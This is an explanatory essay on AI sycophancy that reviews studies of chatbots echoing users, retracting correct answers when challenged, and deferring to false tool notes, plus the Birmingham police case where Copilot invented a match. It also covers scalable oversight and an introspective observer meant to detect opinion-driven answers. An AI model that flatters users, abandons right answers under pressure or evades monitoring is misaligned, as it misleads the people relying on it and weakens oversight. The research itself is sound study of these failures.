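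A user's opinion can itself be evidence, so changing an answer in response to it isn't always a mistake. If a dermatologist says she thinks a mole is malignant, a good adviser should give her opinion some weight even if she mentions no new facts. But an adviser who has already taken her opinion into account can't then independently confirm it.

### How training on approval can produce it

Developers train chat models partly on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate model learns to predict which answers they will prefer. The developers then adjust the chat model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

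Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two equally good answers 55% of the time (an invented figure). The agreeable answer then has the higher predicted rating in every such pair, so training keeps pushing the chat model towards agreement. The model may end up agreeing far more often than the raters' weak preference would suggest.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) lists this as one of several possible causes. A model may also treat a stated opinion as a request for supporting evidence, or continue in the same direction as the user's text because text usually continues that way. Nobody has yet worked out how much each cause contributes.

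Current models still favour the user's side. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chat products in September 2026. The messages described 30 decisions, each in two versions with opposite leanings. Another language model counted the arguments in each reply that supported or opposed the user's leaning. A model whose arguments didn't depend on the user's leaning would average 50% support, because an argument that supports the leaning in one version opposes it in the other.

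All 102 models gave more supporting than opposing arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend since 2024, so newer models are not clearly better or worse on this measure.

### What a chatbot's agreement is worth

A simple model shows how much a user should learn from a chatbot that sometimes echoes her. She faces a question with two possible answers and tells the chatbot which one she favours. With probability s, the chatbot repeats her answer whether or not it is correct. Otherwise it answers independently of her view and is correct with probability a.

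If she is right, the chatbot agrees when it echoes her, and also when it judges for itself and gets the answer right. The chance of agreement is therefore s + (1 − s)a. If she is wrong, it agrees when it echoes her or when it makes the same mistake by itself, and the chance is s + (1 − s)(1 − a). Agreement multiplies the odds that she is right by the first chance divided by the second:

[s + (1 − s)a] ÷ [s + (1 − s)(1 − a)]

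Suppose that a is 0.8 and that she starts with even odds of being right.

| Chance of an echo (s) | Odds multiply by | Her chance of being right after agreement | Her chance of being right after disagreement | How often a wrong user is contradicted |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | (never happens) | 0% |

Disagreement is equally informative at any s below 1, but it becomes less common as s rises. A chatbot that is echoing the user can't disagree, so any disagreement must come from the chatbot's own assessment, and it multiplies the odds that the user is right by (1 − a) ÷ a, or one quarter. At s = 0.5, a user who is wrong has a 40% chance of being told so, compared with 80% from an honest chatbot.

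Even so, the half-sycophantic chatbot is better than no adviser. If the user switches whenever it disagrees, she ends up right 65% of the time, up from 50%. But if she assumes that it never just repeats a user's view, she will think she is right 80% of the time, so her confidence rises by 30 percentage points while her accuracy rises by only 15.

Real chatbots are more complicated than this. How likely they are to echo the user depends on how sure the user sounds, and they give reasons, which the user can check.

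### Growing surer without learning anything

Batista and Griffiths study a chatbot that supplies examples instead of verdicts. They consider a user who updates her beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule but assumes that the examples are a fair sample of the world. In fact, the chatbot makes them up to fit whatever hypothesis she has just told it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people each think hypothesis A is 60% likely and hypothesis B 40% likely. Sixty of them suggest A to the chatbot and forty suggest B. If A is true, 80% of examples are typical of A and 20% are typical of B. If B is true, the percentages are reversed.

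The chatbot gives each person an example drawn as if that person's hypothesis were true. On average, 56 people see an example typical of A, and their belief in A rises to 86%. The other 44 see one typical of B, and their belief in A falls to 27%. The average belief in A across all 100 people is still 60%.

If the chatbot continues in the same way, about sixty people will become nearly certain of A and forty nearly certain of B, while the average stays at 60%. This happens whether A or B is true, because the chatbot's replies don't depend on which is true. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that this kind of advice leaves the average belief unchanged while making each person surer of their first guess.

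The people in this scenario are mistaken only about where the examples come from, and have no bias towards confirming their own ideas. Someone who knew that the chatbot was inventing examples to suit her would learn nothing from them and stay at 60%.

To test the argument, Batista and Griffiths adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960, in which people try to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. People tend to guess too narrow a rule, such as even numbers going up by two, and then test it with sequences that fit, such as 8-10-12. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers were even, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 chose the sequences. The 557 participants saw three sequences, starting with 2-4-6. After each one, they guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be correct, from 0 to 100.

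The experimenters gave the chatbot different instructions for different participants. One version picked sequences that fitted the participant's guess, another picked sequences that did not fit it, and a third used a fixed list of random even numbers. The ordinary version had no instructions about which sequences to pick.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
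|---|---:|---:|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. Most of them still failed, but on average they became much less sure of their guesses, as they should have. With the ordinary chatbot, 94% failed and average confidence rose slightly.

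The evidence that sycophancy caused this is less clear. Batista and Griffiths predicted that sequences chosen to fit a guess would lead to fewer discoveries than sequences chosen to contradict it, but the difference (8.4% against 14.1%) was not statistically significant. They also describe the ordinary chatbot as statistically equivalent to the one that fitted sequences to the guess. For discovery rates, however, their standard of equivalence allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the ordinary chatbot's discovery rate.

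The experiment also had no group working without a chatbot. People working alone tend to test sequences that fit their guesses, so they might have done just as badly. The result shows that people did much worse with the ordinary chatbot than with a random list, but it doesn't show that the chatbot harmed them.

### Slanted advice that brought people together

Conlon and Schwardmann included people without a chatbot, and their result surprised most of the experts they asked. Each of their 1,510 American participants made ten decisions from a set of 30 that other researchers had assembled for an earlier study. Some had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on the participant's own values, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger.

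Participants first said which way they were leaning. For about a third of the decisions, they then made their final choice immediately. For the rest, they first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes, starting with a message that described the decision and usually stated their leaning. The chatbot was either ordinary or had an added instruction to help participants feel confident about their leaning.

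The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for the participant's leaning than one against it. If people accepted such advice uncritically, those who began on opposite sides should have ended up further apart.

| | Arguments supporting the user's leaning | Gap between people with opposite leanings |
|---|---:|---:|
| No chatbot | | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
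| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

*Gaps are in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chatbot.*

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, with both sides moving towards the middle by similar amounts. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap about the same as it would have been with no chatbot. So sycophancy pushed people apart, but something else in the conversations pulled them together at least as strongly.

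The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though not always by much, and in ten of these the narrowing was at least marginally significant. Only one task, pricing two bags of coffee, showed a marginally significant widening, which could easily be chance among 30 tests. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the advice would widen the gap, but the survey had just reminded them about sycophancy.

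The figure of 0.22 is probably somewhat too high as a measure of persuasion, because a conversation that merely made people's choices more erratic could also shrink the gap in tasks with only two options. When Conlon and Schwardmann used participants' stated certainty instead of their choices in the three two-option tasks, the narrowing fell to 0.13 but was still statistically significant.

Noise can't explain everything, because the ordinary chatbot also made answers 0.12 standard deviations more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. The gap narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts or raised more opposing arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that people picked up useful information despite the slant.

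They also suggest that users expect chatbots to be sycophantic and allow for it, like someone in the echo model who knows that s is 0.5 and takes agreement to mean 60%. As evidence, they note that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less. This fits their explanation, but frequent users may also trust chatbots more and so follow them further in any direction.

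Narrower gaps are not always better, because in tasks with no correct answer people may have moved towards the chatbot's view. If two officials who disagreed both consult it and then agree, their manager could mistake their agreement for two independent judgements, as a surgeon might with two pathologists who had seen the same prediction.

### Worse than an honest adviser, better than none

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions do, because they made different comparisons. Batista and Griffiths compared an ordinary chatbot with one whose examples were unrelated to the user's guess, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. In the echo model, an adviser with s = 0.5 raises accuracy from 50% to 65%, whereas an honest one would raise it to 80%. The first adviser would therefore be harmful by Batista and Griffiths's comparison and helpful by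 Conlon and Schwardmann's.

The chatbots also offered very different help. In the number game, the chatbot mainly chose the next sequence, so a participant learned almost nothing if that sequence fitted her guess. In the decision tasks, it could explain a calculation or mention a drawback, and 38% of the arguments it raised went against the user, so a participant could ignore the slant and still learn a new fact.

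People's expectations may have mattered too. Many users have probably noticed that chatbots flatter them. They have less reason to suspect that a chatbot running a number game is choosing numbers to suit their guess, so they may be less likely to correct for it.

People became more confident with the ordinary chatbot in both experiments. In the decision tasks, they became surer that they had chosen well even when there was no correct answer. An official who consults a chatbot may therefore make a somewhat better decision and defend it with more certainty than the improvement justifies.

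Conlon and Schwardmann go too far when they write that AI advice today "tends to improve rather than harm judgment". They showed better accuracy only in tasks with a correct answer, after conversations of a few minutes on topics in which most participants had little personal stake. They acknowledge that chatbots may do more to entrench people's views on subjects close to their identity.

### Leaving out the user

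Much of the research on sycophancy does not involve human users. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure sycophancy and identifies five main methods. Researchers give the model a description of the user, ask it "Are you sure?", insert misleading keywords, pair an image with a false statement about it, or have another language model judge the replies. None of the reviewed studies measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic.

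Batzner and colleagues object that the word "sycophancy" implies an effort to win someone's approval, which a test without people can't show. They would call what such tests measure "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment". The name matters little here, because repeating a user's view adds no evidence for it, whether or not the user likes hearing it. But the objection does identify a gap in these tests, which can't measure whether users recognise the repetition and discount it. The harm depends on whether they do.

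The evidence on whether people recognise the slant is mixed. Batista and Griffiths cite a study by Cheng and colleagues in which people rated sycophantic models as less biased than others, and one by Rathje and colleagues in which users rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality. But participants in the decision tasks found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Perhaps people like some flattery and notice it only when it becomes excessive.

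Studies with users often test chatbots with exaggerated behavior. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found that standard models had no effect on political attitudes, and saw shifts only with models explicitly instructed to be sycophantic or the opposite. Such a study shows what a developer could do to people, but it provides little evidence of what an ordinary chatbot does to them now.

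### A doctor who mentions her diagnosis

Professionals have a particular reason to worry about echoes, because they often consult a chatbot after forming a view. Suppose a doctor is right in about 80% of such cases, and her chatbot has s = 0.5 and a = 0.8. If she types in the case with her diagnosis and the chatbot agrees, her chance of being right rises to 86%. If she treats the reply as an independent opinion, she will estimate that chance at 94%, underestimating her risk of error by more than half.

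Nobody knows the value of s for a hospital's chatbot, but it probably isn't zero, since the model in the trial by Everett and colleagues often repeated the diagnoses that physicians had shown it. That result doesn't separate correct diagnoses from wrong ones, so it can't show how often a doctor's mistake led the model to a wrong answer.

Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which a user's remark such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time, on average, across seven model families. They also cite tests by Fanous and colleagues in which some models gave up correct answers to medical and mathematical questions after the user disagreed.

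Even if the doctor doesn't tell the model her diagnosis, its answer may still partly repeat her view, because a doctor who suspects pneumonia will probably write a summary that emphasizes the cough and leaves out the swollen leg. It is safer to give the model the original notes and test results.

Telling a model not to be sycophantic is less reliable. When Bhalla and Gligorić tried this on debate questions, it reduced sycophancy in some models and increased it in others. They had much more success with worked examples that led the model to consider what it would have answered if the user had suggested the opposite. The examples brought sycophancy scores close to zero in most models, but pushed Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to go against the user, further in that direction.

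### Copilot and the match that never took place

In the autumn of 2025, police in Birmingham, England, used Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot while preparing for a football match, and some of its false output ended up in their case for banning the visiting fans. The official documents don't establish that this was an example of sycophancy, although an official inspection found that the police had shown confirmation bias.

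Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on November 6. A safety advisory group convened by Birmingham City Council had to advise on whether Maccabi's fans could attend. West Midlands Police at first planned to let them come, but changed their minds after speaking to Dutch police on October 1 and reading official Dutch reports about the disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam a year earlier.

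After the police recommended keeping the fans away, the group's chair asked for a clearer rationale. A commander replied on October 10 with a letter about Amsterdam that contained several inaccuracies. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a parliamentary report, some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search. On October 16 the group advised that no Maccabi fans should get tickets. After heavy public criticism, the group met again on October 24 to reconsider, and the police gave it a longer written report.

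That report included a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, investigated at the government's request. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), he writes that one interviewee traced the match to a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had twice told Parliament that AI was not the source. He blamed "social media scraping" in December and a Google search in January, then wrote to say that the source was Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about the use of Copilot. It also saw evidence suggesting that this use was unauthorised.

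The invented match can't explain the original ban, because it appeared in a report for a meeting eight days after the ban. The IOPC (2026), the police watchdog, says that this report "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans", which seems to conflict with Cooke's dates unless the IOPC means the decision to keep the ban. The letter of October 10 is a more plausible influence on the original ban, since it reached the chair before the group gave its advice. But Cooke found that the police's oral briefing on October 16 didn't repeat the letter's errors, though he thought the commanders would have had them in mind.

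Many of the errors could have arisen without AI. The later report said that 5,000 Dutch officers were on duty in Amsterdam. The Dutch police say there were 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The report also said that Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river. The Dutch police told Cooke that one Maccabi fan had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The Home Affairs Committee attributes "some of the key claims" about Amsterdam to a Copilot query but does not say which.

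Cooke found confirmation bias in how the force assessed the fans, but didn't attribute it to Copilot. A force that already regards a group of fans as dangerous will be slow to question a claim that makes them look worse, wherever the claim comes from. This resembles selective adherence. We can't tell whether Copilot was also echoing the force, because neither Cooke's letter nor the committee's account of the searches gives the exact words the staff member typed. The invented match alone doesn't show that it was, since a neutral question can also produce one.

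The case shows much more clearly how authority can pass from people to a machine's output, as it did with the reporters' bylines on AI-generated articles. The group's members saw a police report and had no reason to think that any of it came from a chatbot. Some of the material hadn't gone through the force's intelligence unit, and Cooke concluded that the force hadn't properly validated everything it relied on. The Home Affairs Committee criticised the group for not challenging the police. The local police and crime commissioner, who is supposed to hold the force to account, told the committee that the ban was "not a decision of West Midlands Police".

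In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, three other officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The investigation has not finished.

If the force had kept the Copilot queries with the claims they produced, an officer could have reworded the queries to lean the other way and run them again to check whether Copilot was repeating the user's own view. Checking whether the match took place would have been even easier, because West Ham's past fixtures are public.

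## Checking a model that gives way when questioned

A reviewer who doubts an answer but can't easily check it may ask the model whether it is sure. A retraction is evidence of a mistake only if the model is more likely to retract a wrong answer than a right one, but the reviewer will probably conclude that the answer was wrong if the model takes it back.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and when a reviewer questions each answer, it retracts 60% of its wrong answers and 50% of its right ones. These numbers are invented. The model then retracts 12 wrong answers and 40 right ones. Each answer had a 20% chance of being wrong before she questioned it. That chance rises to 23% (12 in 52) if the model retracts the answer and falls to 17% (8 in 48) if it doesn't, so she learns very little from the model's response. If she also accepts the replacement answers, she ends up with at most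 52 right answers, made up of the 40 the model kept and up to 12 it corrected.

### "Are you sure?"

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 maths and reasoning questions, each with one correct answer. They replied to each answer with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" and no further information.

| Model | Challenge | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
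|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | "Are you sure?" | 2 of 169 (1%) | 7 of 31 (23%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | "You are wrong!" | 14 of 169 (8%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "Are you sure?" | 9 of 131 (7%) | 10 of 69 (14%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "You are wrong!" | 93 of 131 (71%) | 11 of 69 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | "Are you sure?" | 72 of 133 (54%) | 6 of 67 (9%) |
| GPT-5.2 | "You are wrong!" | 30 of 133 (23%) | 11 of 67 (16%) |

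*The counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. The fourth model, Llama 4 Scout, got only 73 questions right at first.*

GPT-5.2 abandoned more correct answers after the mild question than after the blunt contradiction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse. A reviewer who had learned how to challenge one of them would have made serious mistakes using the same approach on the other. Newer models have since replaced all three, and she would have to test those too.

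Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, studied the kind of feedback that AI agents receive while they work through a task. Six models judged whether 200 hotel reviews, half of them fabricated, were genuine. The models, all older than those in the table, were GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

| What followed the first answer | Average accuracy |
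|---|---:|
| Nothing | 60.4% |
| "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer." | 58.6% |
| A request for three reasons on each side, then a final answer | 56.9% |
| A user who thought the opposite and asked the model to reconsider | 54.2% |

*Averages calculated from the results for each model.*

The neutral question changed between 4% and 11% of answers, depending on the model, and made every model slightly less accurate. Asking for reasons on both sides reduced accuracy more, even though it sounds like a more careful review.

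When users contradicted the models, the models went from right to wrong in 19.4% of all judgements on average (13% to 27.5%, depending on the model) and from wrong to right in 6.1%. They gave up about 32% of their right answers and corrected about 15% of their wrong ones, so a retraction would be a sign that the first answer was right.

But the paper's figures are inconsistent. With only two possible answers, those changes should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, not the reported 6.3. If the accuracy figures and the total number of changes are correct, the models gave up about 26% of their right answers and 24% of their wrong ones, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from a retraction about whether the original answer was right.

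The task was also so hard that people barely beat chance, and one of the models was right only 51.5% of the time. When a model has so little information, giving weight to a user's opinion may be reasonable. The experiment used no tools or long tasks, so it is weak evidence about real agents.

Jittham suggests that training on human approval taught the models to treat a request to reconsider as a sign that they had made an error. The study had no access to the models' internals or training, so this is a hypothesis. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes the usual version of this explanation.

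### Retractions that come with new work

A retraction is more useful if the model has redone the problem. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations in which a user disagreed with a model's answer in one line. They compared each replay with the same conversation without that line, because models sometimes change their answers without pressure.

In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to follow two counters through several rounds of arithmetic and say whether the result passed a threshold. When the user stated the opposite view, Sonnet gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. When the user mildly questioned the answer without offering another, the difference was 65 points. Sonnet wrote out new calculations in response to most of the polite challenges, and when it did, its final answer was correct at least 85% of the time.

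When the user stated the opposite view, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. It switched in 98% of the replies that showed no new calculation. A reviewer who sees only "You're right, I apologise" should therefore give the retraction little weight, at least until she knows how the model usually behaves. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) similarly links whether a model gives way or corrects itself to how much room it has to reply.

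She can't learn this from a general sycophancy score. On moral questions, Huang and Zhang found almost no relation between how far a model moved when the user stated an opinion and when the user merely questioned the answer. GPT-5 mini moved 38 points in the first case and 5 in the second.

Giving a model good evidence doesn't fully stop it from giving way either. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a user insisted on a wrong answer although the model had all the evidence it needed. Accuracy fell by 32.9 points for one model and 12.6 for another, gpt-oss. Under pressure, gpt-oss failed to give the right answer to 67 questions it had otherwise answered correctly. It adopted the user's answer in only 19 of those cases and declined to answer in 34, so a model can abandon a right answer without agreeing with the user.

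### Evaluators who have already seen the answer

A reviewer who can't rely on the model's second answer can investigate the question herself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well this works when the reviewer already knows the model's answer. They chose questions that most people can't answer without help, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban (an invented language). Each question had two possible answers. The model was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

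In one experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, then discussed them with an older OpenAI chatbot and answered again. Half of them first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. The discussions raised accuracy from 55% to 71%, which was significantly worse than copying the chatbot's answers. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall, but those who read them did better when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

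Participants correctly answered 72 questions that the model had originally got wrong. In 40 of these cases, they had caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. So questioning a model can help people correct its errors, but this method depends on the model being inconsistent when it is wrong.

The other experiment gave people more time and better sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers recorded how likely they thought each answer was, read the model's answer, and researched online for about 20 minutes. Half also received the model's suggestions for what to look up. Those with the suggestions got 73% right and those without got 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help.

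Most participants had little idea of the answer at first, so their beliefs about the model probably mattered more than their beliefs about the question. Their confidence in the model's answer rose when they read it and again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A participant who confirmed one of the model's claims may have counted that in favour of its conclusion, even if the claim didn't settle the question.

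That is plausible, but the questions the model got wrong may also be ones on which online sources mislead people. Only ten people did the research without seeing the model's answers, too few to separate the two explanations. They got 73% right, about the same as everyone else. Participants in the main experiment moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong, so their research was of some use.

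### Training on those judgements

Developers use judgements like these to train models. If they treat an evaluator's verdict as the standard of correctness, her mistakes become part of the standard. Labelling the model's answers by the freelancers' verdicts would have mislabelled 26% or 27% of them, compared with 25% if a developer had marked every answer correct without reading it.

The evaluators' errors could also do more harm than random errors would. If people tend to approve wrong answers that contain true, checkable details, training will reward the model for producing more such answers.

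Research on supervising models that know more than their supervisors is called scalable oversight. In an early and encouraging result, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed that data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when they exchanged more than one message with the model. The successful participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't. That strategy requires no skill at spotting the model's mistakes, and it becomes less useful as models learn what people used to know better.

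### Asking a second model

A second model can check the first without seeing the user's opinion, but it often has to read another system's findings and can defer to those.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to find security flaws in C and C++ code. They showed the models functions from before and after programmers had fixed a flaw, and added notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes were deliberately false, giving either a false assurance that a missing safety check was present or a false alarm that an existing check was missing. Either way, a model could discover the error by reading the code.

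Across 11 model versions from four companies, false assurances lowered the share of real flaws found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. The drop was significant for five of them. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and sometimes raised it. For example, deepseek-chat correctly cleared 67% of the fixed functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms.

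The models' written answers suggest why. When a note warned of a missing check, deepseek-chat usually went to that line and found the check. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Yet when asked in a separate request to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It could catch most of the false assurances but usually didn't look, much like the students in Skitka's flight simulator who missed problems their aid hadn't flagged.

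Liu and Gao tried several ways to make the models check:

| Change | Result when the notes gave false assurances |
|---|---|
| Word assurances as claims to verify | Flaws found rose from 64% to 82%, but on new code only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance |
| Print the line of code that contradicts the note | No improvement |
| Have the model decide before it sees the notes | A small gain of about 5 points |
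| Check each claim in a separate request, then show which ones the code contradicts | Flaws found rose from 54% to 66% on new code |

*Results for deepseek-chat.*

The separate check did not reduce accuracy when the notes were true. A second model, qwen-plus, found 84% of flaws with the check and 78% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing the refuted claims worked better than leaving them out.

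These results make me doubt that adding a second model is enough. The separate check helped because it made a model go back to the code, which was independent of the notes. A second model that reads a case summary and the first model's conclusion may have no comparable independent source to check. The test was also fairly easy, since a model could refute every false assurance by reading the code, and a real tool's mistakes may be harder to catch.

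### Reporting whether the user's opinion mattered

Another approach is to ask the model whether the user's opinion changed its answer. Models don't normally learn to report accurately on themselves. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an attempt to train Qwen3.6-27B to do this. The researchers added a role called the observer, which answers questions about what the assistant did. The two roles share the same network, but the researchers trained the observer only to be accurate about the assistant.

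The researchers trained the observer to predict how the assistant would respond to a prompt and to answer questions about responses shaped by a hidden instruction, such as one to talk like a pirate. They then tested it on different tasks, including one on sycophancy that used quarrels people had described online.

The researchers first asked the assistant 15 times whether the writer was in the wrong, using three neutral wordings, and kept only cases with a stable answer. They then added a user's opinion on the opposite side and asked five more times. They counted the opinion as having changed the answer if the assistant adopted the user's view at least four times, and as having made no difference if it kept its original view at least four times. They dropped the cases in between, which left 750 of each kind. For each case, the observer saw one conversation that included the opinion and judged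 whether the assistant would have reached a different conclusion without it.

The observer scored 0.863, where guessing would score 0.5. Given one case where the opinion had changed the answer and one where it hadn't, the observer would rate the first as more likely to have changed about 86% of the time. On a smaller set of 400 cases, the ordinary assistant scored 0.754 when asked directly about its own answer, and a much larger model that read the conversation scored 0.697.

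That is a real improvement, but a reviewer would still get many false warnings. An observer with this score might catch 78% of the changed answers while wrongly flagging 22% of the others. If the user's opinion changes one answer in ten, the observer would flag 78 changed answers and 198 unchanged ones out of every 1,000, so more than two thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

Real conversations could be harder, because the test left out the cases where the opinion only sometimes changed the answer. It also covered only opinions the user stated outright, not one-sided summaries of a case. The observer's report doesn't show whether the answer is right, since a user's opinion can move a model towards the truth.

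The researchers tested one model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and they didn't check the observer's longer explanations. The observer and the assistant share a network, so a fault in one could affect the other. They advise developers not to reward or penalise the assistant based on the observer's reports, because the assistant might learn to evade them.

A reviewer who has the original question may not need such a report, because she can delete the opinion from it and ask again several times in new conversations.

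## Laws that require a human reviewer

Deleting the user's opinion from a question and asking the chatbot again takes time, and an employer may not pay for that time unless the law requires a proper review. Several laws require a person to take part in automated decisions, but they are much vaguer about what that person must do.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule behind the SCHUFA case, as a general ban with listed exceptions. The ban covers only decisions made "solely" by automated processing, so an organisation needs a human reviewer only if it wants to keep a decision outside the ban, or if it relies on an exception such as consent and the affected person asks for human intervention.

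So an organisation can avoid the ban by adding a reviewer, and the cheapest reviewer is one who approves everything. European regulators tried to close this loophole in 2018 with guidance that a reviewer counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The supervisor with forty files has the authority but doesn't look at the data, so that review wouldn't count.

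The European Commission wants to loosen the rule. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) points out that under the Commission's proposal, Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the member states appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed on a negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations come next, so the existing rule still applies.

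### Article 14 and automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in credit scoring, policing and medicine. The company that develops such a system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. It must build in oversight measures or specify measures for the system's user to take. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. In the benefits case, the software company would be the provider and the agency would be the deployer, while the supervisor would owe no duty under either article.

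Article 14 also requires that a reviewer be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. The reviewer must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output (the article's term is "automation bias").

Knowing about automation bias may not protect a reviewer from it. Skitka's students and the participants in Fysh and Bindemann's face-matching experiment followed the machine despite warnings. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require the provider or the deployer to measure how many of the system's errors reviewers catch.

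The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as a face search of security footage. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. Two people comparing the same two faces can both mistake a lookalike for the culprit, as the detectives in the Williams case did.

The oversight duties don't bind anyone yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment and law enforcement, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the postponed duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives August 2, 2028, as the date for AI built into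 regulated products. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The bodies writing them missed two deadlines in 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

### Washington's rule on face recognition

A 2020 Washington State law let state and local agencies use face recognition for some purposes, but only if high-impact decisions were "subject to meaningful human review" (Green 2022, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). Human review was therefore a condition of using the technology for such decisions, whereas under Article 22 it is a way to avoid a restriction.

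The law defined meaningful review as review by trained people with the authority to change the decision. The definition doesn't cover how well they review, so a trained detective who glances at two similar faces and agrees with the software would meet it.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green, who also ran the loan experiments with Chen, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, eight were guidance, and ten concerned controversial risk tools used in criminal courts and child welfare. Some policies restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human input.

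Green argues that these policies share two flaws. The first is that, according to most of the research, people can't reliably do what the policies require. The policies rarely cite evidence that people can, and those that mention research do so mostly to warn about over-reliance. He finds the lack of evidence especially striking because governments often defend the algorithms themselves as "evidence-based".

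The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that a useless review still makes a faulty algorithm look safe, so an agency can keep using it. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the low-level official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

Green would put the burden of proof on agencies. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves officials' decisions and that the planned oversight works. The agency would then have to publish this justification and win public approval. Adding a human reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy.

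His first claim is too broad for the current evidence. The dermatologists who used CORA usually resisted its wrong answers, and some suppliers improved on the credit limits that software recommended. But other reviewers made things worse, and it would have been hard to predict which ones from their job titles, which is a good reason to make each agency test its own reviewers.

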